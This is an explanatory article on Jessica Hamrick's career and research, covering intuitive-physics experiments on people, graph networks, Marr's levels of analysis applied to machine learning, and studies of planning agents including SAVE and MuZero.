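# Jessica Hamrick on mental simulation, planning agents and value alignment

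## Hamrick's career and the ideas behind the research

Jessica Hamrick is a cognitive scientist and machine-learning researcher who studies mental simulation, which means imagining step by step how a situation could unfold in order to predict, judge or choose. For example, someone might imagine adding a plate to a tall pile and see that the pile would fall. Hamrick has run experiments on how people do this and has built artificial agents that plan in a similar way. They have also worked on value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what a person wants. In 2017 they co-wrote "Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment", which uses models of human teaching to help a robot work out a person's goal.

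### Career

Hamrick grew up in Earlysville, Virginia, and entered MIT in 2007. Hamrick's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2019) lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science, both finished in 2012. Hamrick first worked in a robotics group at the MIT Media Lab, then moved in January 2010 to the Computational Cognitive Science Lab, where Joshua Tenenbaum supervised their master's thesis on the role of mass in people's physical reasoning. There they also began publishing with Peter Battaglia, who later co-authored much of Hamrick's work at DeepMind. From August 2012 to October 2017, Hamrick did a PhD in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, under Thomas Griffiths. The doctoral thesis, *Metareasoning and Mental Simulation*, is about how people decide what to simulate and for how long.

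Hamrick was an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in the summer of 2016. They joined as a research scientist in November 2017 and became a senior research scientist in May 2019. By 2023, when they gave the talk *Understanding and Improving Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* at the University of Bristol, they were a staff research scientist. In a note for *Models of Mental Simulation*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, Hamrick writes that their last post at DeepMind was senior staff research scientist, that they helped develop reasoning methods for Google's language models Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5, and that they now work at the startup Reflection AI. There they work on reasoning and reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage that shapes a language model after it has learned from a large body of text.

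The move came after late February 2025. Hamrick was still at Google DeepMind when they wrote *If federal funding for science is cut*, an opinion piece for Charlottesville Tomorrow that cites news reports from that month. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026 and published its weights on the 16th, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes "Jess Hamrick" in a long alphabetical list of contributors. The list gives no roles, so it supports crediting Hamrick with a part in Beam but not with any particular method.

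Hamrick also wrote software for other scientists and teachers. As a graduate instructor at Berkeley, they led the conversion of a course on computational models of cognition from MATLAB to notebooks, documents that mix text, runnable code and results, and ran a server where 220 students did their assignments. Hamrick's program nbgrader lets instructors write assignments as notebooks, release them to students, test the submissions automatically and mark the rest by hand. PyVideo's *nbgrader*, the description of a 2017 conference talk, calls it a tool "developed by and for instructors". The program is part of Project Jupyter, the open-source effort behind the notebooks, whose steering council Hamrick joined in March 2015. The Association for Computing Machinery gave the council's members its 2017 Software System Award and named Hamrick among the recipients (ACM, 2018). The fifteen recipients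 were the largest team ever to receive the award, according to NumFOCUS's *Jupyter recognized by premiere computing society*.

### The basic concepts, with a stack of dishes

A world model is whatever lets someone predict the result of an action before taking it. For example, someone stacking a plate and a bowl on a small shelf can predict that the bowl will sit steadily on the plate, but that the plate may well slide off the bowl. In an artificial agent, the world model is a part of the program, often a neural network, that takes in the current situation and a possible action and predicts the next situation and usually the reward.

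Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each dish it places and loses 10 if a dish falls, which ends the round. It may also stop at any time, for no points. The first dish never falls, but a bowl placed on the plate stays there 95 times in 100, while a plate placed on the bowl stays only 60 times in 100. Starting with either dish earns 1 point, but the choice affects the rewards the agent can expect afterward. The action value, written Q, accounts for this because it is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation.

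With the plate already down, adding the bowl is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points on average, so the Q of starting with the plate is 1.45. With the bowl down, adding the plate is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the agent does better to stop, and the Q of starting with the bowl is 1.

A model-free agent, one without a world model, has to learn these figures from broken crockery. In the method called Q-learning, it adjusts its estimate after every move:

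Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" takes the highest Q among the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count (here they count fully). When the estimates are right, the term in brackets averages zero. This condition is one form of the Bellman equation, the standard statement of what a reinforcement learner is trying to solve.

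A model-based agent uses a world model to learn or to choose actions, so it can make some of its mistakes in simulation instead of with real dishes. Planning means using the world model to compare possible courses of action. In tree search, the current shelf is the root of a tree, and each possible action is a branch leading to a predicted new shelf, which has branches of its own. The agent scores the ends of the branches and carries the scores back to the root, as in the arithmetic above for two dishes. Ten dishes can go up in 3,628,800 different orders, so following every branch is impractical. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method in game-playing programs, runs imagined sequences one at a time and steers later ones toward moves that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. The agent can also use a learned Q to estimate the value of the rest of a branch, which lets the search stop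 after a few moves.

Errors in the world model carry over into the search. If the model wrongly gave the plate a 99 in 100 chance of staying on the bowl, the Q-value of starting with the bowl would be 1.89, and the agent would choose the worse move even though its calculation was correct.

Thinking also takes time that the person at the shelf could use for other things. Metareasoning is deciding what to think about and for how long, given that tradeoff. Suppose the person is leaning toward the bowl, and imagining one more attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of changing their mind to the plate, a gain of 0.45 points. The extra thought is then worth 0.045 points on average, so it is worthwhile only if the time it takes is worth less than that. Nobody knows the value of a thought before having it, so a real metareasoner must estimate that value too.

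So far the points have been fixed in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the goal or reward that someone pursues from what they do. A watcher might see a person set an old teacup aside instead of adding it to the stack. Perhaps 80 in 100 people who worry about the cup would do this, compared with 20 in 100 who mainly want to save space. If the watcher first thought the two motives equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives a probability of 0.8 that the person is worried about the cup. These figures have to come from a model of how people choose. In a common model, an action is more probable the higher its Q is for someone with that goal. If the person put the cup down only because the phone rang, the watcher will draw the wrong conclusion. The 2017 alignment paper considers a further complication, in which the person knows that a robot is watching and acts partly to teach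 it.

### Graph networks

A world model can be structured in different ways. The simplest neural network would take in the whole shelf of dishes as one long list of numbers, and its design wouldn't reflect the fact that every plate obeys the same physics. A graph network is a neural network that represents a scene as objects and the relations between them. Each dish is a node, with numbers for its position, speed and weight. Each contact between two dishes is a pair of edges, one in each direction. Another set of numbers describes properties of the whole scene, such as the strength of gravity.

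Each round of computation updates the edges, then the nodes, then the description of the whole scene. For every edge, a small network takes the numbers describing the edge, the two dishes it joins and the scene, and computes a new description of the contact, such as how hard the bowl presses on the plate. A second small network then updates each dish using the sum of the results from its incoming edges, the dish's own numbers and the scene's. Finally, a third network updates the description of the scene from the sums over all edges and all dishes. Every contact uses the same edge network and every dish the same node network, so the program can run unchanged on a stack of four dishes or fourteen. Information travels along the edges one contact per round, so in a stack of five plates, the effect of a push on the top plate takes four rounds to reach the bottom one.

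Battaglia, Hamrick and 25 colleagues set out this scheme in "Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks" (2018), which is partly a review and partly a position paper. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution to another independently of the data. The paper starts from people's ability to handle new situations by recombining familiar parts, which the deep learning of the time often lacked. A network that must describe the world as objects and relations, and must reuse the same rules for all of them, has less to learn about each new arrangement. The designer supplies only that form, and the network learns from data what the rules are and what the numbers representing the objects and relations mean. The paper therefore rejects the choice between hand-built structure and learning from scratch.

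The paper's evidence came mostly from earlier systems. One physics predictor of this kind, trained to predict a single step ahead, stayed accurate on scenes with half or twice as many objects as those in its training data. That is good evidence that the bias helps once someone has divided the scene into objects, which is easier for a stack of plates than for soup. The paper concedes that it leaves open how a machine should find objects in raw images, and that recursion and "if this, then that" procedures are hard to express as a graph.

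### Levels of analysis and kinds of evidence

The 2018 paper joined an ongoing debate over whether deep learning systems can reason with symbols or have a concept of an object. Two years later, in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) argued that such debates keep repeating without resolution because the participants lack a common frame of reference. They proposed using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level covers the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that achieve the goal, and the implementation level covers how brain tissue or software carries them out.

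Marr's followers mostly use his levels of analysis to study existing biological systems, while Hamrick and Mohamed apply them to methods that people design. Their first case is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal is to choose actions that maximize reward, its algorithm is Q-learning, and its implementation includes the neural network that turns screen images into action values. The complaint that DQN does not really know what a ball is can mean different things at different levels, and people can argue about it without noticing this. At the computational level, the reply is that the reward is points in a game, so anyone who wants DQN to represent objects should make that part of the goal. At the implementation level, the complaint is that this type of network is poorly suited to representing objects, and Hamrick and Mohamed point to graph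 networks as one alternative.

The levels apply to parts of a system as well as to the whole, and Hamrick and Mohamed analyze DQN's visual network again by itself. A program that finds the shortest route through a set of cities can search symbolically at the algorithmic level while a neural network supplies the rules of thumb that guide the search. They conclude that "symbolic or deep" is often the wrong question, since many systems are both. They expect readers to dispute which levels they have assigned things to, and welcome this because it exposes assumptions.

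Other researchers have pointed to limits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that the DQN analysis describes the learning process. The term "Q-learning" refers to how the network acquired its values, not to what the trained network does internally when it picks a move. Finding that out takes further work on the network itself. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. It also notes that research on the best use of limited thinking time, which includes metareasoning, blurs the line between goal and algorithm.

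Hamrick and Mohamed offer the levels as an aid to debate, but the levels also help determine what evidence can test a claim. A researcher can test a claim about what a system computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, by observing its behavior across enough cases. But many procedures can produce the same outputs. If one person stacks dishes by imagining each pile and another follows the rule "big ones at the bottom", they will agree every time on ordinary crockery. To tell the procedures apart, a researcher needs a case where they give different answers, such as a small iron pot beside a large paper plate, or a trace of the process, such as an answer that takes longer when there is more to imagine. Interfering with the procedure and seeing what changes is better still. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly pairs measurements of perception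 with the computational level and causal manipulation of circuits with the implementation level.

Hamrick's work draws on three kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Experiments on people yield judgments, errors and response times. These are direct evidence of what people compute, but researchers have to infer how they compute it. With a trained agent, researchers can switch off the planning, leave the rest alone and measure how far the score falls, which they can't do with a person. The result shows how that agent works, but may not apply to another design, let alone to people. The 2017 alignment paper relies on formal analysis tested on simulated people. It derives what a robot should do if people choose their actions in a certain way, then tests the robot on simulated people who choose in exactly that way. Such a test can show that the mathematics is consistent and how much a robot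 stands to gain if the assumption is true, but finding out whether real people behave like the simulated ones requires experiments on people.

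## Experiments on how people simulate physical events

Someone who glances at a tall stack of dishes can usually tell whether it is about to fall. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine". The physics engine in a video game takes the positions, shapes and weights of the objects in a scene, calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. They hypothesized that people predict physical events by running similar but rough and noisy simulations.

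Ullman (2026) explains in *Intuitive Physics* that the intermediate steps of a simulation in this sense must correspond to states the world could pass through. The simulation need not be a mental picture. The rule "if it's tall, it'll fall" has no such steps, though it can give the same answer about a particular tower.

### Will the tower fall?

An ordinary physics engine gives one definite outcome for each tower. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum got a graded answer by running the engine many times on slightly different versions of the scene. Before each run, the model shifts the blocks at random, because an observer can't see exactly where they are. The typical shift is a fifth of a block's shorter side. The model also adds a small random force, about as strong as a light tap. Its answer is the share of blocks that fall, averaged over all the runs. A sturdy tower scores close to 0, but a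 delicately balanced one can score close to 1 even if it would really stand, because almost every shifted version collapses.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated how likely each was to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the model's random shifts and forces, the correlation was only 0.64. People rated one tower that would stand as among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted. Participants saw the true outcome after each rating, but ten others who never saw it gave nearly the same ratings, so learning during the experiment explains little of the result.

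The researchers had chosen the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the first correlation is not a strong test. The later experiments are more convincing because they kept the earlier settings wherever the task allowed. They also compared the full model with versions that left out something people should have considered.

| Question | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no uncertainty) |
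| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (equal weights) |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (equal weights) |
| Which color will mostly fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles ignored) |
| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 (obstacles ignored) |

Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from visual cues, such as the number, height and position of the blocks. Combinations of these cues did worse than the physics model in every experiment, including a follow-up in which all the towers were equally tall. The cues also had to be tailored to each new question, while the same physics model could answer all of them. These results are good evidence against the cues they tested, but a much larger set of learned cues might do better. Ullman lists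 that possibility among the current alternatives to simulation.

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus object that ratings reveal little about the process behind them. If a pendulum's string is cut mid-swing, for example, a person could find where the weight lands by simulating its flight or by using a formula, and the answer would be the same. Davis and Marcus also point to Hegarty's 1992 study of eye movements, which suggested that people work through a pulley system one part at a time, whereas a physics engine has to update all the blocks of a collapsing tower together. The tower experiments therefore mainly show that people's judgments take account of weight, obstacles and uncertainty roughly as noisy Newtonian physics would, and show less about how people reach those judgments.

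### Which blocks are heavier?

A general physics engine should also help people infer an event's causes. Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation*, using towers of five blocks in one color and five in another. Blocks of one color were ten times as heavy as the others. Participants watched the tower fall or stay up, then said which color was heavier.

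The model simulates each tower under both possibilities and compares the results with what happened. Suppose, for example, that a tower would fall with probability 0.8 if the green blocks were heavier and 0.2 if the purple ones were. If the observer thought the two equally likely and then saw the tower fall, Bayes' rule would give a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 that green is heavier. A second tower with equally strong evidence would raise this to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

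In the first experiment, which used new colors for every tower, 81 people chose the heavier color correctly 82% of the time. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of people choosing each answer. This overstates the fit, because any model that picked the heavier color correctly would already match people's answers, which were mostly correct. When Hamrick and colleagues compared the model with people on which towers were difficult, the correlation was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.51.

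They then replaced the engine's probabilities with participants' own ratings of whether each tower would fall. The correlation for difficulty rose to 0.60, close to the 0.69 correlation between two halves of the participants. This is good evidence that people use the same knowledge to predict falls and to infer weight, but weaker evidence that this particular engine describes that knowledge.

Hamrick and colleagues used the model to pick 20 towers from 6,000 candidates, looking for those whose outcomes would best reveal the heavier color. The 82% therefore measures how well people do when the evidence is unusually clear.

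Two further experiments kept the colors the same, so that people could learn from one tower to the next. Among 85 participants, accuracy generally rose, but it dropped between the 14th and 20th towers. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that hearing the same question repeatedly made some people think they should change their answer. They tested this with 401 new participants, some of whom first answered after one tower and others only after several. On these first answers, accuracy increased with the number of towers seen. Among people who answered five times, the trend was too uncertain to show that they had learned. So people can combine evidence across towers, though repeated questioning seems to make this learning harder to detect.

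Davis and Marcus had also argued that simulation would be hopelessly inefficient for many kinds of physical reasoning. Hamrick and colleagues replied that people may need very few simulations. If people average several noisy simulations, their answers should vary less than if they run only one. If a single simulation has variance σ² and other sources of noise add ω², judgments that use n simulations should have variance σ²/n + ω². The ratings in the mass study fit n = 1 best. A similar analysis of the 2013 experiments had given between three and seven simulations.

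Running only a few simulations takes less effort, but each one could still be demanding. Hamrick and colleagues conceded that people probably can't simulate ten objects in detail, since they can keep track of only a few moving objects at once. If people do simulate these towers, they must be using something simpler than the model's physics engine.

### Do people simulate more when the outcome is uncertain?

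Running the same number of simulations for every question would waste effort on easy cases. In *Think again?* (2015), Hamrick, Smith and colleagues proposed that people follow the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Each simulation counts as a vote for one of two answers, and the person stops when one answer leads by a set number of votes.

Here is an illustration with a lead of two. Someone imagines whether a ball will go through a hole, and each simulation says "yes" with probability p. If the first two simulations agree, the person stops. If they disagree, the score is level and the process starts again. Two simulations agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the average number needed is:

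2 / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The average number of simulations is about 2.4 when p is 0.9, about 3.8 when p is 0.6, and exactly 4 when p is 0.5. The extra simulations also make the answer more reliable. When p is 0.9, the person answers "yes" about 99% of the time, compared with 90% after a single simulation. When p is 0.6, the share of "yes" answers rises from 60% to 69%.

To test the idea, Hamrick and colleagues showed 320 people a ball moving across a screen for about 0.8 seconds. A gray box then covered the ball, and participants judged whether it would go through a hole in the wall. The researchers varied the size of the hole and how narrowly the ball went in or missed. People answered correctly 72% of the time and took about a second on average. They were slower on trials where they disagreed with one another, as the rule predicts.

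A lead of two fit the response times best. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's answers and 0.67 with their response times. However, an alternative model that always ran one simulation correlated slightly better with the answers, at 0.80, and almost as well with the times, at 0.66.

The two models perform so similarly because both allow extra time for each bounce, and bounces had a large effect. People took about 0.80 seconds to respond when the hidden path had no bounces, 1.03 with one and 1.25 with two. The main evidence that people vary the number of simulations comes from comparing trials with the same number of bounces. The lead-of-two model's predictions had correlations of 0.45, 0.19 and 0.18 with response times for zero, one and two bounces, while the one-simulation model's predictions had almost no correlation with them. This supports the idea that people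 think longer about close calls, but the effect is modest.

Response times partly answer the complaint that people's answers alone can't reveal the process behind them. But the same stopping rule explains slow decisions in many tasks that don't involve physics, so slowing down on close calls is not specific evidence of simulation. The effect of bounces is stronger evidence, because the ball traveled the same distance on every trial and a longer path therefore can't explain the extra time. Following the path from one event to the next would explain it, although working out each angle by geometry would also take longer. Hamrick and colleagues found that bounces added more time than the uncertainty in their simulations could account for, and left the reason for later work.

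### Steadying a tower with glue

In *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (2018), Hamrick, Allen and colleagues asked people to steady towers of two to ten blocks by gluing blocks together before gravity came on. People lost a point each time they used glue and earned one for each block that stayed in place. They earned ten more if they used the least glue that would hold the whole tower.

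The 25 participants who finished, all volunteers from DeepMind, averaged 900 points out of a possible 1,977. They spent about 4.4 seconds choosing where to put the first glue and 2.1 seconds on each later choice, which suggests that they planned ahead or needed time to take in the tower. Ten said they worked from top to bottom. Unnecessary glue accounted for 73% of all participants' errors. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that people were unsure of the blocks' exact positions and so overestimated the danger of a fall, as in the earlier tower experiments.

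Four artificial agents did the same task. Three learned by reinforcement learning and had no physics simulator. The simplest of these received the tower as a single list of numbers and scored below the human average. The second used an object-based graph network, scored about 884 points more than the first, and beat the human average. The third used the same kind of network with added information about which blocks were touching, and scored another 183 points more. The fourth agent used a perfect simulator to predict the result of gluing each contact and chose the one that left the fewest blocks falling. It scored 156 points more than the third.

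The comparison with people is uneven because the learning agents trained for 300,000 rounds and received exact block positions, while people had nine practice towers and a picture. Hamrick and colleagues say they did not intend the agents as models of human thinking. The graph-network agent also made different mistakes from people, and only 41% of its errors were unnecessary glue. Still, it beat people at a physical task without simulating any physics, so success at such a task is poor evidence that a person or agent is simulating.

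### Mistakes and shortcuts

The strongest evidence against the idea that people simulate events with a realistic physics engine comes from their mistakes. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) returns to the pendulum with the cut string. When people draw the weight's path, they often get even its general shape wrong, but they do much better when placing a bucket to catch the weight. If people used one accurate engine for both tasks, their accuracy should not differ so much, since the physics is the same.

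The 2016 mass paper had already suggested in reply that people may use accurate predictive knowledge in catching tasks but more error-prone ideas about how motion works in drawing tasks. That is plausible, but it limits the hypothesis, because the engine no longer explains physical reasoning in general. Researchers then need to say in advance which tasks use the engine.

Both sides agree that people sometimes predict physical events without simulating them. If a ball and a green target are inside a closed box and a red target is outside it, anyone can see that the ball will reach the green target first. People answer such questions faster than a simulation model predicts. Hamrick and colleagues treat the choice between simulation and simpler reasoning as a problem of metareasoning. Ullman describes newer hybrid theories in which the mind combines the two or switches between them depending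 on context.

In another challenge, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley, Davis and Gureckis reported in 2020 that people commit the conjunction fallacy in physical judgments, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. To take a made-up example, someone might think it more likely that a plate will slide off a stack and break than that it will slide off at all. Every simulation in which the plate slides off and breaks is also one in which it slides off, so counting outcomes over a single set of simulations could not produce that judgment, however noisy the simulations were.

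In 2021, Bass, Smith, Bonawitz and Ullman responded that people may simulate only part of a scene. Someone who simulated different parts for different questions would be counting different sets of simulations, so the answers would no longer have to be consistent. This could reconcile inconsistent answers with the theory that people simulate events, but it risks making the theory too flexible, because researchers could explain almost any mistake if they can decide afterward what people left out.

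Davis and colleagues also object that researchers tend to study events that physics engines handle well. The range of events studied has widened since the first tower experiments, and *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* applies the simulation approach to liquids. But no single engine covers everything people reason about, and Davis and colleagues point out that even household cutting tools are hard to model.

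### Evidence from 2026

Researchers can test partial simulation by predicting a particular simplification and looking for its effects. Game engines often draw an object in fine detail but use a rougher shape to detect collisions. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) reports signs that people do something similar. Participants expected objects with hollows to collide too early, as if the hollows were partly filled in. They were also worse at noticing small additions inside a hollow than equivalent changes on an outward bulge. Random noise would not produce this difference, so the result favors systematic simplification over the 2013 model, which combines accurate shapes with uncertain positions.

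In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from electrodes in the upper parietal cortex of two men with paralysis. Both men watched videos of block towers and judged either where most of the blocks would fall or which of two colors was more common. The area responded more strongly when they judged where the blocks would fall, although the two tasks were equally difficult.

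One of the men also watched objects roll or fly toward a target and either hit or miss it. The researchers trained a program to tell hits from misses using brain activity recorded during the rolling videos. It could then do the same for the flying objects 300 milliseconds before contact. A program trained on the flying objects could tell hits from misses for the rolling ones 400 milliseconds before contact. The signal that carried over came from cells that had responded more to physical events in the earlier tasks. These recordings suggest that the area represents a coming collision in a way that doesn't depend on one kind of motion, though the results for individual cells come from a single person.

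The area may not be only for physics. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* found that regions active when people predict how objects will move also respond when people remember locations on a grid. Keeping track of locations would be useful for simulation, but also for other methods. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that even a brain system devoted to physics could work by general rules.

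Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the brain reaches its predictions step by step. Their recordings reveal an expected outcome before it happens, but the brain could also produce that result by linking the visible motion directly to "hit" or "miss". Brain activity that tracks a hidden object through its intermediate positions in order, before the person answers, would be more direct evidence of simulation.

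## Experiments on agents that plan with a world model

Between 2017 and 2023, Hamrick and co-authors studied when planning helps an artificial agent and how much planning is worthwhile. In some experiments they turned planning off or limited it, and in others they replaced the world model with a perfect simulator.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

The bouncing-ball study suggested that people run more simulations when an outcome is uncertain. *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) presents an agent that learns to do something similar. The agent must steer a spaceship to a mothership past up to five planets, whose gravity bends the ship's path. It can fire the thrusters only once, and the ship must arrive exactly 11 time steps later.

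The agent has a controller and a manager. The controller proposes a thrust, and the manager either executes it, which ends the round, or sends it to a world model that predicts where the ship would go. After each prediction, the controller uses the result to propose a new thrust, and the manager chooses again. The manager can send up to ten thrusts to the world model.

Each prediction has a price, τ. If the agent makes n predictions and then misses the target by an amount that earns a loss L, its total cost is:

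L + nτ

The manager learns by trial and error to keep this total low, so another prediction is worthwhile only if it cuts the expected loss by more than τ.

On scenes with five planets, an agent that never simulated had an average loss of 0.583. Any loss above 0.15 is off the target. Agents that always made a fixed number of predictions did better, even with a poor world model, and far better with a good one. Their lowest average loss was 0.375 with a simple neural network as the world model, 0.117 with a forerunner of graph networks, and 0.068 with a perfect simulator.

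The agent with a manager made more predictions on harder scenes. Its total cost was typically 11% below that of the best fixed-length agent when both used the graph-based model, and 15% below when both used the perfect simulator. The comparison is demanding because the best fixed number of predictions was different for each cost per prediction, and the researchers identified it from the results. Choosing between world models was harder. When the manager could use either the simple network or the graph-based one, it usually picked the more reliable model, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best fixed-length agent.

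### Learning from a search

The gluing study showed that a graph network could steady a tower without simulating any physics. In *Structured agents for physical construction*, Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) gave agents harder tasks that required designing a structure, such as a shelter over obstacles. Their best agents used graph networks to choose actions like "put this block on that one" instead of coordinates. Adding tree search raised the median score from 2.17 to 2.72 out of 3 on the hardest scenes of a task that required connecting targets to the floor. On a shelter task with a limited supply of blocks, it raised the score from 3.60 to 4.61. Search without a learned policy did poorly even with 1,000 simulations per move. The main results relied on the environment's own simulator, and the team had only mixed success with learned models.

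The construction agent discarded most of what its searches computed. It trained only on the actions it took, so it learned little about the bad ones that the search had ruled out. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy called SAVE, which trains the network on the values the search computes.

Suppose the network gives action A a Q of 0.8 and action B a Q of 0.5. The search treats these estimates as if it had already tried each action once. It then simulates A twice, with a return of 0.2 each time, and B once, with a return of 0.5. The new estimate for each action is the average of the network's value and the n simulated returns:

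Q_search(s, a) = [ Q_net(s, a) + R₁ + … + Rₙ ] / (n + 1)

This gives 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent takes B. Ordinary Q-learning would then update only the value of B, so the network's estimate for A would stay at 0.8 and the next search would start from the same mistake.

SAVE trains the network with two losses. The Q-learning loss, L_Q, uses real experience and penalizes the gap between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The amortization loss, L_A, penalizes disagreement between the network and the search. To compute it, SAVE turns each set of Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

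p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b)

L_A = − Σ p_search(a) log p_net(a)

L = β_Q L_Q + β_A L_A

The sum in the first line runs over all actions b, and the sum in the second over all actions a. SAVE averages the losses over a batch of stored experiences, and the two β values set how much each loss counts. In the example, the network gives A a share of 0.57, but the search gives it only 0.48, so training pushes the network toward B. Comparing shares makes sense because a few simulations give only rough values. A version trained to match the exact values did worse on average and varied more between training runs.

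SAVE did well with just ten simulations per move. In one test, 95 of the 100 actions available at each step ended the round. SAVE learned the task, while an agent modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero struggled. That agent learns from how often the search tries each action, and these counts are a poor guide when the search has tried only a few actions, most of them bad. With 50 or more simulations, the AlphaZero-style agent also did well.

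SAVE also beat the other agents on the construction tasks, including a pure search with 1,000 simulations. On a new task, building a track for a marble, an agent without search did worse than SAVE even after ten times as many rounds of training. Across 14 Atari games, SAVE's median improvement over a comparable Q-learning agent was 40%, though the gains ranged from 0.5% on Hero to 1,734% on Frostbite. These experiments are good evidence that an agent can search with little computation, but they all used a perfect world model, so they don't show how well SAVE copes with a model's mistakes.

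### Taking MuZero apart

MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019, learns its world model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* to find out which uses of planning matter most.

MuZero first turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its world model takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another network takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, which is the expected future reward. MuZero trains its hidden states only to give good predictions of rewards, values and policies, not to predict future images.

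To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside this learned model. At each branch it follows the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c π(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

π is the network's policy, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25 in these experiments. The score favors actions that have done well so far and actions that are likely under the policy but have seldom been tried. When the search ends, the share of simulations that began with each action forms a new policy. MuZero picks its move from this policy and trains the network to imitate it.

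Search can therefore help by giving the network something better to imitate, by choosing the actions that produce the training data, and by choosing the trained agent's actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes. Where they removed search, they replaced it with a one-step lookahead for learning and with the network's policy for acting.

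They tested the versions on eight tasks. Three were video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and a simplified Pacman with changing mazes. Two were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Go on a small 9×9 board. The other three were simulated control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. In the table, an untrained agent scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

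| Search for learning | Search for gathering data | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Using search in training accounts for most of the improvement, and searching in the final test typically adds only about ten points. But these figures are medians, and the results differ greatly between tasks. The next table gives the scores, rounded to whole numbers, of the three versions that used search during training but not in the final test. The tasks that depended least on search in the final test come first.

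| Task | Search for both | Search for learning only | Search for gathering data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100 | 92 | 109 |
| Simplified Pacman | 97 | 68 | 105 |
| Cheetah | 95 | 89 | 76 |
| Ms. Pacman | 93 | 46 | 58 |
| Sokoban | 88 | 69 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 77 | 86 |
| 9×9 Go | 56 | 49 | 35 |
| Acrobot | 33 | 0 | 28 |

Performance in Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search in the final test. The full MuZero won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, but an agent with the same kind of training won only 40% when it played without search. In Hero, searching in the final test made no difference.

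If an agent does well without search in the final test, its skill may still come from planning, because its network learned to imitate searches throughout training. The high scores without search mean that the network had already learned most of what it could from planning about those tasks.

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how far ahead the search looked during training. In most tasks this made little difference, and looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but hurt in the simplified Pacman. They concluded that many popular test environments, including some that seem to need careful reasoning, may not require much of it.

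### When more search makes things worse

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether trained agents improve when they have more time to plan, as might be expected if planning is a form of reasoning. They gave the agents up to 625 simulations per move, though most had used 50 or fewer in training. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. One likely reason is that small errors in the world model add up over a long imagined sequence.

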